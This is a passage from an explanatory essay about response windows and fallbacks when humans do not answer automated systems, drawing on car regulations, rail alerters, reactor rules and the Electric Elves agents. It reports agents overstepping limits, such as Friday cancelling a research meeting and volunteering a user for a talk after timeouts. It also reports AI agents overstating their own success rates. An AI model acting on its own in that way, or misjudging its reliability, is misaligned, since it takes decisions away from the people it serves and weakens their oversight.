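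The approval rate that favours a veto rule in an office can therefore mislead when conditions change. If nearly every object that looks like an incoming missile is one, firing when the operator stays silent protects people. But the same software with the same error rate will mistake more friendly aircraft for missiles when more of them are flying. Counting only the nine missiles and the two aircraft, two of the eleven targets were friendly. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training to make that possible.

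A rule requiring consent would not by itself have saved the Tornado, since the crew that fired on it did consent. They were checking the computer's classification mainly against information from the same computer, and had little time to get any other. A veto rule has the same weakness, and under it an operator who is unsure and does nothing in effect approves the shot. Experiments, rather than the inquiries into these losses, are needed to determine whether people catch more errors under one rule than the other.

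### When silence can count

A veto rule gives someone control only if the request reaches her. The shop's operator is at lunch and hasn't seen the notice, so her silence at 12:55 doesn't mean she accepts the action. The agent should try to reach the deputy before it acts. For the same reason, HiveMQ's default of continuing after five minutes is risky for anyone who hasn't switched on its alerts.

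She also needs enough time to understand the request before the window closes. For the payment fix, she has to read the change and perhaps call the bank. If this takes ten minutes, a five-minute window lets her object only on instinct. A designer can test the window by putting a deliberate mistake in a request, giving it to someone who would normally receive such requests, and timing how long they take to find the mistake. Sixty seconds would have been too short to pass this test for many of Claude Code's questions, and the Tornado's crew could not have passed it with the information they had.

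Finally, someone must be able to undo the act. Claude Code doesn't save a version of the code each time it stops for an answer, as one user warned in the discussion with Thariq, so an agent that continues on a guess may overwrite work that exists nowhere else. Software developers often assume they can undo such changes because they keep old versions of their code. Another user had rebuilt lost files from the record of the conversation, a second operation of the kind HiveMQ's test rules out. Reversing the shop's deployment would restore the old software but wouldn't bring back customers who had bought elsewhere.

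Designers can often keep the veto rule by making the action easier to undo. A background agent can finish its work without changing the main program by opening a draft for review. The shop's agent could send one payment in a hundred through the new code at 12:55 and the rest when the operator returns. If the fix is bad, it harms about half as many payments as the original fault.

An interceptor missile has no partial option. Nobody can undo a hit, or the damage from a real missile that arrives while the interceptor is still on its launcher. A veto rule may still be the right choice, but the protection has to come from accurate classification, because an operator with a few seconds can add very little.

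## Moving to a safe state when nobody answers

A car driving itself along a motorway sometimes reaches a stretch it can't handle and asks the driver to take over. If nobody answers, its designers program it to slow down and stop. It can't keep driving while it waits for an answer, because it covers about 30 metres every second on a road it can't handle alone.

Engineers call the result a safe state if the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose the operator has arranged for the agent to switch to a backup payment company, which charges more but works. At 12:55 the agent makes the switch and leaves its question about the fix open. Customers can pay, whereas a refusal at the timeout would have left the shop's payments failing. When the operator returns at 1:05, she can still refuse the fix because of the bank's changes.

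### The case for a prepared fallback

The operator may be at lunch, at home ill, or halfway through reading the code. Switching to the backup is tolerable in each case, so the agent doesn't need to work out why she is silent. Under a veto rule, the result depends on how likely she was to approve and how much harm a bad fix would do, and the agent may know neither very well.

People can also test a prepared action before they need it. The switch to the backup is the same every time, so the shop can rehearse it on a quiet morning and see how long it takes. Each fix the agent writes is new, and the automated tests may miss a mistake in it. The operator also approved the switch before anything went wrong, when she had time to think.

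### Automated lane keeping, step by step

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies these ideas to cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways and similar roads at up to 130 km/h. The driver can look away from the road while the system is on, but must stay available to take over.

The car checks whether the driver is available before it needs an answer. It must ask the driver to take over if they leave the seat for more than a second or unbuckle the seat belt. It also looks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, and must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds. If the driver seems unavailable, the car gives a warning, and if they haven't responded after 15 seconds, it sends a full request to take over.

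The request starts with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. At the same time, the car must shut off any film or game on its built-in screens. Within four seconds, it must make the warning stronger and include something the driver can feel. The car keeps driving throughout and may slow down, but it shouldn't stop unless it has to, for instance because something is blocking the road.

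If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a standstill. The manoeuvre may begin no earlier than ten seconds after the request. The car switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. It must stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder if it can change lanes and is otherwise usually its own lane.

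The driver must have at least ten seconds to respond. If an event is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car must request a response early enough to allow for those ten seconds and still stop before that point. At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs another 160 or so to stop at 4 m/s², so it must make the request more than half a kilometre ahead. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres is enough.

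For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a load that has fallen from a lorry, the car must ask as soon as it detects the problem. If the car or its lane-keeping system fails severely, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting ten seconds. When a collision is imminent, the car acts without waiting for an answer. It brakes as hard as necessary, or steers around the obstacle if it can do so safely, and then carries on driving if the danger has passed.

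The regulation also limits what counts as an answer. Once the car has asked, taking hold of the steering wheel ends automated control only if the car confirms that the driver is paying attention, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This makes it less likely that a sleepy driver who grabs the wheel will take control by accident. The driver can still take over after the manoeuvre has begun. If nobody does, the car stays where it stopped until someone drives it away, and the system won't switch on again until the engine is restarted.

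A driver who fell asleep could go unnoticed for 30 seconds, and the warning could last another 15. The takeover request must then run for at least ten seconds, so the car would begin to stop after 55 seconds at the earliest. At top speed, it would travel about two kilometres in that time. This is acceptable only because the car can still drive itself. Whether ten seconds is long enough for a driver who is awake but absorbed in a film depends on measured takeover times and on how well people drive just after taking over.

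### The newer UN rules

The four-second and ten-second limits come from the regulation's current series of amendments. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) describes a later supplement that dealt with lane changes and the system's status after the engine starts.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved broader rules for automated driving, including rules for cars that need no driver, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026) explains that the rules were issued as a Global Technical Regulation, a template that countries such as the United States and China may adopt or ignore, and as a UN Regulation, which binds the countries that apply it. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the binding version, No. 185, on 30 July, and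 it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

The new UN rules separate driving features that rely on a person to take over from those that don't. If a feature relies on a person who doesn't respond, the car must move by itself to a "mitigated risk condition", according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. The feature must also check that the person is ready before handing over control.

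Under these rules, manufacturers have to prove safety less through tests with a fixed pass mark and more through monitoring cars in use and a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A manufacturer would presumably have to defend its response window in its safety case. Response windows could then suit each car better than a single figure would, but outsiders may find them harder to compare.

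In the spring, regulators were still deciding what kind of stop was good enough. A draft of the official guidance suggested that features without a standby driver could meet a lower standard. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed a correction requiring every feature to aim for a safe place where traffic rules allow stopping. UN Regulation No. 157 and the new rules may also overlap for some time. Under a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), No. 157 would no longer apply to a lane-keeping system already approved under the new rules.

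### Trains that check on their drivers

Railways used this kind of fallback long before cars did. Commission Regulation 1302/2014, which covers locomotives and passenger trains in the European Union, requires a device that monitors whether the driver is using the controls. If the driver does nothing for a set time, the device gives a warning, and if the driver still doesn't react, it brakes the train to a stop. The maintenance workshop must be able to set the time before the warning to anywhere between 5 and 60 seconds.

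The US Federal Railroad Administration ties the interval to speed. Under its rule for these devices, which American railways call alerters, the interval in seconds is 2,400 divided by the track speed in miles per hour, plus or minus ten seconds. That gives 40 seconds at 60 mph and 60 seconds at 40 mph. The train covers two-thirds of a mile in both cases, so the formula in effect limits how far a train can go without any sign of an attentive driver. A software designer could similarly have the agent act after a set number of failed payments instead of a set number of minutes.

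A train's device checks only whether the driver is there, and the driver can respond by pressing a button, whereas a driver asked to take over a car has to look up, understand the traffic and start steering. This is why a train can allow only a few seconds between its warning and the brakes without stopping constantly. However, pressing the button is weak evidence that the driver is alert, because a tired driver can learn to do it while barely noticing the track.

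The dead man's pedal, an older device, is meant to stop a train when the driver releases it. Near Waterfall, south of Sydney, in 2003, a driver had a heart attack and the pedal stayed down, apparently under the weight of his legs. The train derailed at high speed, killing him and six passengers. European devices now treat one action held for too long as inactivity. The attention check in Regulation No. 157 guards against a similar failure.

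Stopping usually works well for a train because the signalling keeps other trains out of the section of track it occupies. Nothing comparable protects a car that stops on a motorway. Even for trains there are exceptions, such as a fire in a tunnel, when it is often better to drive out before stopping.

### Thirty minutes without an operator

Nuclear engineers assume that people will be slow to respond, so they require the plant to manage without them until they are ready. Car designers, by contrast, usually work out how long the car can manage on its own and then ask whether a driver can respond in that time.

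Under the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association's *Safety Reference Levels for Existing Reactors* (2014), a reactor's safety functions must work automatically, or through natural forces such as gravity, so that nobody in the control room needs to act during the first 30 minutes of an accident. If a design depends on an earlier action, the plant's owner has to justify it. Engineers say that the analysis gives "no credit" for operator action in this period. When they analyze a pipe break, for example, they check whether the fuel stays cool enough if the operators do nothing to help.

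The half hour gives the staff time to understand what has happened. An accident can set off many alarms at once, and the first explanation may be wrong. Nobody could design a car's response window this way today, because the car would have to drive safely for half an hour through conditions it has just reported it can't handle. Regulation No. 157 requires the same thing on a smaller scale, since the car must keep driving for at least ten seconds after its request.

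The rule protects against operators who respond too slowly, but it doesn't stop them from acting early and making a mistake. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. Within a few minutes the operators, who wrongly believed that the reactor's cooling system was too full, sharply reduced the flow, and part of the core melted. A longer period of automatic operation would have helped only if the operators had also been less willing to intervene or had instruments that showed the water level in the core.

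A reactor also shows that a safe state may need continuous support. Inserting the control rods stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel still produces heat, at first about 6% of the reactor's full power, and needs cooling for a long time. The reactors operating at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but three of them melted down after the tsunami knocked out the power for their cooling. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool itself for 72 hours without operators or mains power. Achieving this much better safe state required a different kind of plant.

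### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping in a live motorway lane to avoid a crash may cause one. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that a "minimal risk condition", the usual name for the position a car reaches after its manoeuvre, is only the least risky option at that moment and may still be too dangerous. They consider a stop in a motorway lane usually unsafe and the hard shoulder usually the least risky place. Their rankings are illustrative and not based on crash data, but the speed difference between a stationary car and the traffic behind it makes the order plausible.

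Braking without regard to the surroundings is a particularly poor fallback. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation in which a car with a remote human driver lost its connection and braked in a straight line on a city street with another vehicle behind it. The researchers varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and judged the fallback unsafe under their assumptions.

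After the stop, someone also has to decide whether the car should stay there, drive on, or creep to a better place. The right choice depends on why the car stopped, and Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 possible reasons, from flash ice to a power failure. A remote operator may have several cars to deal with and incomplete data about each. The connection could also fail while the operator is moving a damaged car, leaving the car across two lanes. Existing rules give little guidance about this stage, although an international standard for these manoeuvres requires a person to be involved before the car resumes its trip.

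A fallback can therefore replace one unanswered request with another. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars were already stopped while they waited for remote workers, which was part of the problem. If many cars head for the same hard shoulder, it may not have room for them all.

The best way to avoid an unacceptable stop is to limit where a car may drive itself. Kröger and Brettin suggest that if stopping on some road would be unacceptable, the car shouldn't drive itself there, even if it could normally handle the road. Regulation No. 157 already includes a simple rule of this kind. A lane-keeping system may operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during its minimal-risk manoeuvre, rather than just stop in its lane.

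Brettin and colleagues extend the argument to remote driving. Suppose an automated car reaches roadworks that it can't handle and a remote driver steers it through. If the connection fails halfway, the remote driver can't stop the car safely, and the automated system is outside the conditions it was designed for. Companies usually choose roads with good network coverage to reduce this risk, but no one can guarantee the connection. The researchers would allow the car into the roadworks only if it had a separate system able to bring it to an adequate stop there. Safety would then no longer depend on network coverage, though better coverage would still mean fewer stops.

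This reply is convincing, but acting on it would make the cars less useful. Many roads have no hard shoulder, and roadworks are where an automated car most needs help. A regulator has to weigh the lost journeys against the danger of bad stops, and good data would make that easier. Consumer Reports (2026) asked the US road safety regulator to collect data on the distance driven under automation and on whether a car involved in an incident had asked someone to intervene or had begun moving to a minimal risk condition.

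### Tasks with no safe state, and the cost of building one

An aircraft can't pull over and wait if its pilot stops responding, and for most of aviation's history there was no automatic alternative to flying on until the fuel ran out. Garmin's Autoland, which the US Federal Aviation Administration first certified in 2020, can choose a runway and land certain small aircraft when the pilot is incapacitated. A task that lacks a safe state may therefore acquire one, but in this case engineers had to automate a whole landing to provide it.

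Sometimes a person can achieve the same result with little effort by choosing a fallback in advance. The three firms in the joint bid will be out of the competition if nobody approves a price by five o'clock. But the director could approve a fallback price in the morning, which the agent would submit at ten to five if it had heard nothing more. That price might be less favourable than the one the agent wants to propose, but the director would have chosen it and the firms would stay in the competition.

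An air-defence crew facing a possible missile has no safe option, because firing may kill a friendly pilot and holding fire may let a real missile through. Better identification equipment can make either error rarer, but no third action avoids both. In such cases the designer still has to choose between a consent rule and a veto rule.

Where a safe state is possible, reaching it can require considerable extra hardware and software. A car that changes lanes while moving to a safe state needs sensors that cover the front, sides and rear. It must also be able to stop when something it normally uses has failed, which may require a second power supply, extra sensors, or separate software. Kröger and Brettin recommend such duplicates, preferably of different designs so that one fault doesn't disable both, but warn that they add expense and complexity.

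The shop faces the same burdens on a smaller scale. It has to pay the backup company to remain available and keep its own connection up to date. If nobody tests the connection for a year, the agent may switch to a service that no longer works and stop every payment. A shop with few customers might reasonably decide that a deputy with a phone is better value. The case for paying for a backup is much stronger in a car or a reactor, where doing nothing can be fatal.

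### Why a better safe state allows a shorter window

The worse the safe state, the longer it is worth waiting for an answer before using it. Suppose the shop has no backup company and its only prepared fallback is to close the checkout. While the fault stops one payment in fifty, each minute with the checkout closed loses as many sales as 50 minutes of the fault. If the operator is likely to answer within ten minutes, the system should keep the checkout open while it waits.

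Suppose instead that the backup is good, and its extra fees cost the shop a quarter as much as the failed payments do. The agent should then switch as soon as it finds the fault at 12:40 and ask about the fix afterwards. Waiting for a response before switching would only lose money. The operator can take an hour over lunch and another hour over the code, because customers can pay the whole time.

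A car's safe state is rarely that good. Even stopping on the hard shoulder is risky enough that the driver should have a chance to prevent it, and waiting a few more seconds for a response is more valuable when the car would otherwise stop in a live lane. But the car can wait only while it can still drive safely. After a severe failure, it may have to stop at once, however dangerous the location.

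Designers can ease this conflict by doing part of the fallback early. For example, a car travelling at 130 km/h might detect roadworks 300 metres ahead. If it holds its speed, it must start braking in less than four seconds to stop in time at 4 m/s². If it slows to 60 km/h as soon as it asks for help, the driver has about 13 seconds before the car must begin its final stop. Slowing down more than triples the time to respond and has little downside if the driver takes over.

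Software can work the same way. An agent that is due to delete old customer records can first hide them from the staff who use the database, which it can quickly reverse, and delete them only after someone approves. If hiding the records removes whatever made the request urgent, the agent can wait until Monday for the reviewer's answer.

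## Calculating when to stop waiting

A designer who has chosen a fallback must also decide how long the system waits before using it. HiveMQ's default is five minutes and Claude Code's timer ran for one, regardless of who is answering or how much harm a delay would do. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) argued that the system should calculate the wait for each decision from how good the person's answer is likely to be, how soon it is likely to arrive and how much harm the delay does. They reached this view after a fixed time limit failed in their own office.

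### The timeout that cancelled a meeting

In 2000 a research group at the University of Southern California began using Electric Elves, a team of software agents that handled the group's daily arrangements. Each member had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a talk and order lunch. Friday tracked the user's location and could ask the user questions through a dialog box on a workstation or a message to a handheld device.

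Friday's hardest regular decision was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. It could ask the user, who usually knew, or guess from the user's location. But if it asked and got no reply, the user's colleagues would be left waiting in the meeting room.

The first version of Friday learned from its user when to ask. For each decision, it recorded a dozen facts, what the user wanted to do, and whether the user would let Friday make such decisions alone in future. It used these records to build two sets of rules, one for choosing an action and one for choosing whether to ask. When the rules required Friday to ask, it waited indefinitely. Colleagues turned up for meetings and wasted time waiting for a reply that never came.

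The researchers then gave users five minutes to answer, after which Friday acted on its own. This worked better at first, but some dramatic failures followed once the system was running around the clock. Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out and it had to choose something. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, also after a timeout. Tambe's Friday also cancelled a meeting with the division director, but the cause was overgeneralising from its training examples, not the timeout.

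After five minutes without an answer, Friday had to make the decisions it was worst at. Its rules required it to ask because the user wanted to make those decisions, and five minutes of silence gave it no new information about them.

### The value of asking and then acting

Scerri and colleagues write each plan as a string of letters. H means the human controls the decision, A means the agent does, and a number in brackets limits the time. H(5)A means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then act". H alone means waiting indefinitely, and A alone means acting at once. Another symbol stands for an action that allows more time for the decision, such as postponing the meeting.

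Earlier researchers had compared the expected value of asking with that of acting. LookOut, a calendar assistant that Eric Horvitz described in 1999, chose between acting, doing nothing and asking its user. But Horvitz's model didn't allow for a user who fails to answer in time, so it didn't show how long to wait.

The calculation for H(T)A, where T is the length of the response window, needs a few quantities. Let h be the quality of the human's decision and a the quality of the agent's. W(t) is the wait cost after t minutes. The function p(t) describes how likely an answer is to arrive at each moment, and S(T) is the chance that none has arrived by time T. In slightly simpler symbols than the paper's, the expected value is

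V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [h − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [a − W(T)]

The integral covers the cases in which the human answers in time. If she answers after three minutes, the result is worth h minus the harm done by three minutes of delay. The integral weights the value at each moment by the chance of an answer then, and adds up these weighted values from the request to the timeout.

The part after the plus sign covers the case where she doesn't answer, which has probability S(T). The agent then decides, which is worth a. We still subtract W(T) because the agent has waited the full T minutes.

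Setting T to zero gives the value of acting at once, and letting T grow without limit gives the value of waiting indefinitely. The formula also works for other fallbacks. If the system moves to a safe state at the timeout, a is the value of that state.

### When the best limit is no limit

According to Lemma 1 in the paper, the agent should plan to take the decision back if, at some moment, the expected cost of waiting any longer exceeds h − a, the human's advantage in decision quality. Otherwise, it should keep waiting. The expected cost must be calculated given that the human hasn't answered yet, a condition the paper's formula leaves unstated.

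Suppose the response rate is constant and each minute of delay does as much harm as the last. If the person takes five minutes to respond on average, the agent can expect to wait five more minutes whether it has just sent the request or has heard nothing for an hour. So if it was right to ask in the first place, it is still right to wait an hour later. The harm the delay has already done doesn't change this, because acting now can't undo it.

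The shop's payment fault illustrates this odd result. The fault does the same harm every minute, and deploying an unchecked fix does as much damage, on average, as seven and a half minutes of the fault. This example assumes the operator would catch every bad fix, and it leaves out what happens after she refuses one. If she takes five minutes to answer on average, the agent should wait for her with no time limit. If she takes ten minutes, it should deploy the fix without asking. Fifteen minutes is never the single best window, whatever her average response time.

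The result shows that a long wait is not in itself a reason to stop waiting. A time limit needs a better justification, such as each minute of delay doing more harm than the last, or an answer becoming less likely. The shop may still have good reason not to let payments fail all afternoon, because real response rates are rarely constant, and an hour of silence suggests that the operator isn't there.

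### The stopping rule

Where a limit does make sense, the best one is easy to find. Scerri and colleagues mention in a footnote that one can differentiate the expected value and set the result to zero. The derivative of V(T) is p(T) × (h − a) − S(T) × W′(T), where W′(T) is the rate at which the wait cost is rising. Dividing by S(T) turns p(T) into the response rate, r(T), because it leaves only the people who haven't answered yet. The agent should therefore stop waiting when

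W′(T) = r(T) × (h − a)

The system should stop waiting when the loss from one more minute of delay equals the chance of getting an answer in that minute multiplied by how much better the human's decision would be than its own.

In an invented example, the human's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 4, so hers is worth 6 more. She responds at a constant rate of 0.2 per minute, or after five minutes on average. The loss from waiting t minutes is 0.05t², which grows slowly at first and then faster. Waiting another minute adds about 0.1t to the loss and brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The two are equal after 12 minutes, when the chance that she still hasn't answered is about 9%.

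Lemma 1 would not have produced the 12-minute limit. After seven minutes of silence, the expected cost of waiting indefinitely has risen to 6, which equals the human's advantage. From then on, acting immediately is better than waiting indefinitely, so there should be a limit. But at seven minutes, waiting another five minutes and then acting is better than either.

Now suppose the operator has more requests to deal with, and her average response time doubles to ten minutes. The response rate falls to 0.1 per minute, and a further minute of waiting brings an expected gain of only 0.6. The best window falls to six minutes, and about 55% of requests go unanswered. The formula gives these expected values:

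| Response window | Average response 5 minutes | Average response 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None (act at once) | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 minutes | 7.35 | 5.49 |
| 12 minutes | 7.73 | 4.82 |
| 20 minutes | 7.62 | 3.25 |
| No limit | 7.50 | 0.00 |

The agent should stop waiting sooner for the busier operator, because each minute of delay loses as much value as before but is half as likely to bring an answer. A longer window would be right if the aim were to get an answer to a fixed share of requests. To leave only 9% unanswered, the agent would have to wait 24 minutes, and the result would be worth only about 2.5, less than if it had acted at once.

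The size of the mistake also depends on how fast people respond. With the quicker operator, any window of six minutes or more works reasonably well, and even an unlimited wait loses only 3% of the best value. With the slower operator, an unlimited wait is much worse than never asking. A team that tests its timeout in a quiet week, when people respond quickly, could easily conclude wrongly that the length hardly matters.

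With the six-minute window, the agent now makes more than half the decisions, which the formula doesn't account for. Nobody decided that the operator should have less control. If the shop finds this unacceptable, it would do better to send her fewer requests or find her some help than to lengthen the window.

### When silence changes the odds

The 12-minute window assumes that the operator is as likely to answer in the eleventh minute as in the first. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance she has gone home, and that if she is at her desk, she takes five minutes on average to answer. The response rate starts at 0.1 per minute, the same as for the overloaded operator, but it falls as the silence makes it more likely that she has left. After ten minutes it is below 0.03. With these assumptions, the best window is just under four minutes.

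The software can do better if it can tell whether she is at her desk, because it can then wait 12 minutes when she is there and act at once when she isn't. Electric Elves used the same kind of information. Users took about five minutes to answer a question on their workstation, but about an hour on a handheld device. Deciding whether to give a talk took them about two days.

A response rate that rises during the wait is harder to handle because the stopping rule covers only the next minute. The agent has to compare the losses over the whole wait with the value of an answer. At 12:40 the shop's operator is at lunch and almost certain not to answer in the next minute, so under the rule the agent would act immediately, even though she will be back at 1:05. Waiting for her would mean 25 minutes of failed payments, and her check is worth only seven and a half, so the agent still shouldn't wait.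 If one fix in five were bad instead of one in twenty, her check would be worth 30 minutes and waiting could be the better choice.

Deadlines simplify the problem. The agent preparing the joint bid loses almost nothing by waiting until just before five o'clock, so even a small chance of an answer justifies waiting another minute. It should stop waiting at the last moment it can still submit the bid, allowing for a slow connection.

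### Electric Elves in use

To do the calculation, Scerri and colleagues replaced Friday's learned rules with a Markov decision process, a planning method that works out the best action for every situation the agent might reach, taking account of what could happen next. Friday's plan for a meeting covered about 2,800 situations, which differed by factors such as the time, the user's location and whether the user had replied. If the user left the office, Friday could change how long it waited.

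Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Some users had fewer than 20 meetings and others more than 250. For most users, about half of their meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes on its own.

Friday didn't repeat any of the dramatic failures after the change. It still made mistakes, but they were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much calculating the wait helped, because the new planner also considered the harm of a wrong cancellation and could postpone a meeting to gain time. The users belonged to the research group that built the system, and nobody used a different version for comparison.

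The researchers also used a simpler version of the model to calculate the expected value of each plan for a user who stayed in one place:

| Meeting and user's location | Act at once | Wait indefinitely | Ask, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 |
| Small meeting, away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 |
| Small meeting, at the meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 |
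| Large meeting, in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.7 |
| Large meeting, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 |
| Large meeting, at the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 |

The user was an active participant in the small meeting and a passive one in the large meeting. In five of the six cases, the best plan is to ask the user and then act. In the sixth, the user is away and many people are waiting, so asking first gains nothing.

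The enormous negative numbers come from the assumption that the cost of waiting grows exponentially, which means a few very long silences can outweigh everything else in the average. No late meeting does that much harm, and Scerri and colleagues say they chose an exponential partly because it simplified the mathematics. If the cost had risen steadily and the response rate had been constant, Lemma 1 implies that waiting indefinitely would have been the best plan wherever asking was worthwhile at all. The case against unlimited waiting therefore depends on how quickly people waiting in a meeting room become annoyed, which the researchers assumed and didn't measure.

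The model helps explain why the five-minute limit failed. H(5)A has a high value when the user and Friday make about equally good decisions and a very low value when the user's decision is ten times as good, but Friday used the same limit in both cases.

One part of the system did not need a new calculation each time. Friday agents bid on behalf of their users for the job of presenting at research meetings, and another agent decided when to close the bidding. The cost of delay was the same for each meeting, and bids arrived in a similar pattern, so the researchers replaced the planner with three lines of code that followed a single ask-then-act plan. In a replay of three auctions, the planner had closed the bidding with 25%, 14% and 29% of the time left, and the new code closed it with 26%, 20% and 23% left. Where conditions vary this little, a designer can do the calculation once and use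 a fixed timeout.

To see whether the results applied beyond their office, the researchers generated random teams of 3 to 25 decision-makers. Each had its own response rate and decision quality, and one was an agent that could answer instantly but made worse decisions than the others. When the cost of waiting rose very slowly, the best plan was usually to give the decision to the best decision-maker and wait. When it rose fast, the best plan was usually to give the best decision-maker a short time to answer and then let the agent act. At rates in between, the best plans varied much more and often involved asking several people or buying time. In 70% of cases, the best plan involved passing the decision on more than once.

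No people took part in this experiment. If the model is right, the experiment shows that one plan can't suit every team, but the 70% figure depends on the range of teams the researchers chose to generate.

### Planning in seconds

Friday's planner divided time into steps. That works for a meeting, where a minute rarely matters, but a planner with coarse steps may miss the right moment in an emergency. Finer steps multiply the number of situations the planner has to consider, until it becomes too slow to use. The planner in *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) avoids this by treating time as continuous, and it gives the best action for any amount of time remaining.

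They tested it on a simulated disaster in which a person directs six fire engines. The person takes about three seconds to make a decision and the agents about half a second, but the person's decisions are better on average. In one example, the best plan leaves the decision with the person as long as more than 3.6 seconds remain before the deadline, then gives it to the agents. The timeout depends on how much time is left, not on how long the person has had, so someone who receives the request late has less time to answer. The system never sends a request that would arrive too late to be useful.

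RIAACT also allows for the person being wrong, whereas Friday's planner treated its users' answers as correct. In earlier disaster simulations, human advice had sometimes made the team perform worse, because the person could see the whole city but not what each fire engine faced. Under RIAACT, an agent that expects a human decision to turn out badly can spend some of the remaining time trying to resolve the disagreement, if the planner calculates that there is enough time left.

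In 50 runs of each test, the planner's approach saved more buildings than always accepting or always rejecting the human's decision. The benefit shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve. But the human was simulated too, and the researchers assumed that half of the disagreements the agents raised would be useful. The tests show that the planner makes good use of accurate inputs, but they don't establish whether a real fire commander would resolve a disagreement with a computer in nine seconds.

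### Asking before the answer is urgent

The stopping rule treats the loss from waiting as fixed, but an agent can reduce it by asking early and working on something else while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that are missing a piece of information and can either search for it or ask a person who is only sometimes available. In the paper's model, an agent can't finish by guessing, so it has to decide when to ask and what to do while waiting.

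Wang and colleagues proved that having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask sooner. Suppose a purchasing agent needs to know the longest delivery time its manager will accept, which may be in the records of earlier orders. If it still has prices to compare, it should often ask the manager at once and compare them while it waits, but if it has nothing else to do, it should search the records first. In one of their numerical examples, the chance that the manager ends up answering rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one more unit of other work.

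They also found that the agent does better if it can keep searching after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In the same example, the total cost falls only slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, and the manager answers more questions than before. Designers who judge an agent by how rarely it interrupts people would count both changes as failures, even though both agents are following the plan with the lowest total cost.

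When several agents share one person, each question also delays the others. Wang and colleagues' method estimates these delays for each pair of tasks. In 864 simulated cases, it reduced penalties by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. Like Scerri and colleagues, they assumed that the system starts with the probability that the person is available and the penalty for each delay.

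### Estimating response rates from incomplete records

A designer would normally estimate the response rate from past requests, but the timeout distorts those records. Suppose people take ten minutes on average to answer and the system stops waiting after six. It records only the answers that arrive in time, which take about 2.7 minutes on average. A designer who uses that figure in the earlier example will calculate a window of about 22 minutes, when the best window is six.

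The solution is to count the unanswered requests too. If the response rate is constant, a good estimate of it is the number of answers divided by the total time spent waiting, including the waits that ended without an answer. In this example, 100 requests would bring about 45 answers in 451 minutes of waiting, which gives the correct rate of 0.1 per minute. To find out whether the rate changes as a wait goes on, the system has to wait longer than usual on some requests, preferably ones where a delay would do little harm.

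People may also change their behaviour once they know about the timer. Some Electric Elves users deliberately arrived a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective on the project, lists social norms among its lessons. An operator who learns that the agent will act after 12 minutes may stop answering questions she finds tedious. The recorded response rate will then fall, and the calculation will shorten the window further, even though she could have answered in time.

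### Agents that overrate themselves

The calculation also needs an accurate estimate of how good the agent's own decision would be. If the agent overrates its decision, it underestimates the human's advantage and stops waiting too soon.

Present-day agents often overrate themselves. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to estimate their chance of completing a task before, during and after the work. Some agents that succeeded only 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%. Suppose a right decision is worth 10 and a wrong one nothing, the human is always right, and the response rate and penalty for waiting are the same as in the original example. An agent that knew its true success rate was 22% would wait almost 16 minutes and act alone about 4% of the time. One that believed it was 77% would wait less than five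 minutes and act alone about 40% of the time, and most of those decisions would be wrong.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same bias in three methods of getting agents to state their confidence, and suggests that agents tend to justify an action once they have committed to it. The scores were still useful for ranking decisions by reliability, but they needed correcting before they could be treated as probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on language models' calibration mixed and notes that training on human feedback can make a model's stated confidence less reliable.

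A designer can work around this by judging the agent's decision quality from its record rather than its own estimate. After each timeout, someone can check whether the agent made the right choice. Checking only the requests that people answered isn't enough, because those may have been easier. The designer can then use the agent's confidence to sort requests into groups and set a longer window for the groups in which it has done badly. Kaddour and colleagues also got better-calibrated estimates by asking agents to look for bugs in the work instead of asking whether it was correct.

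### Whose costs count

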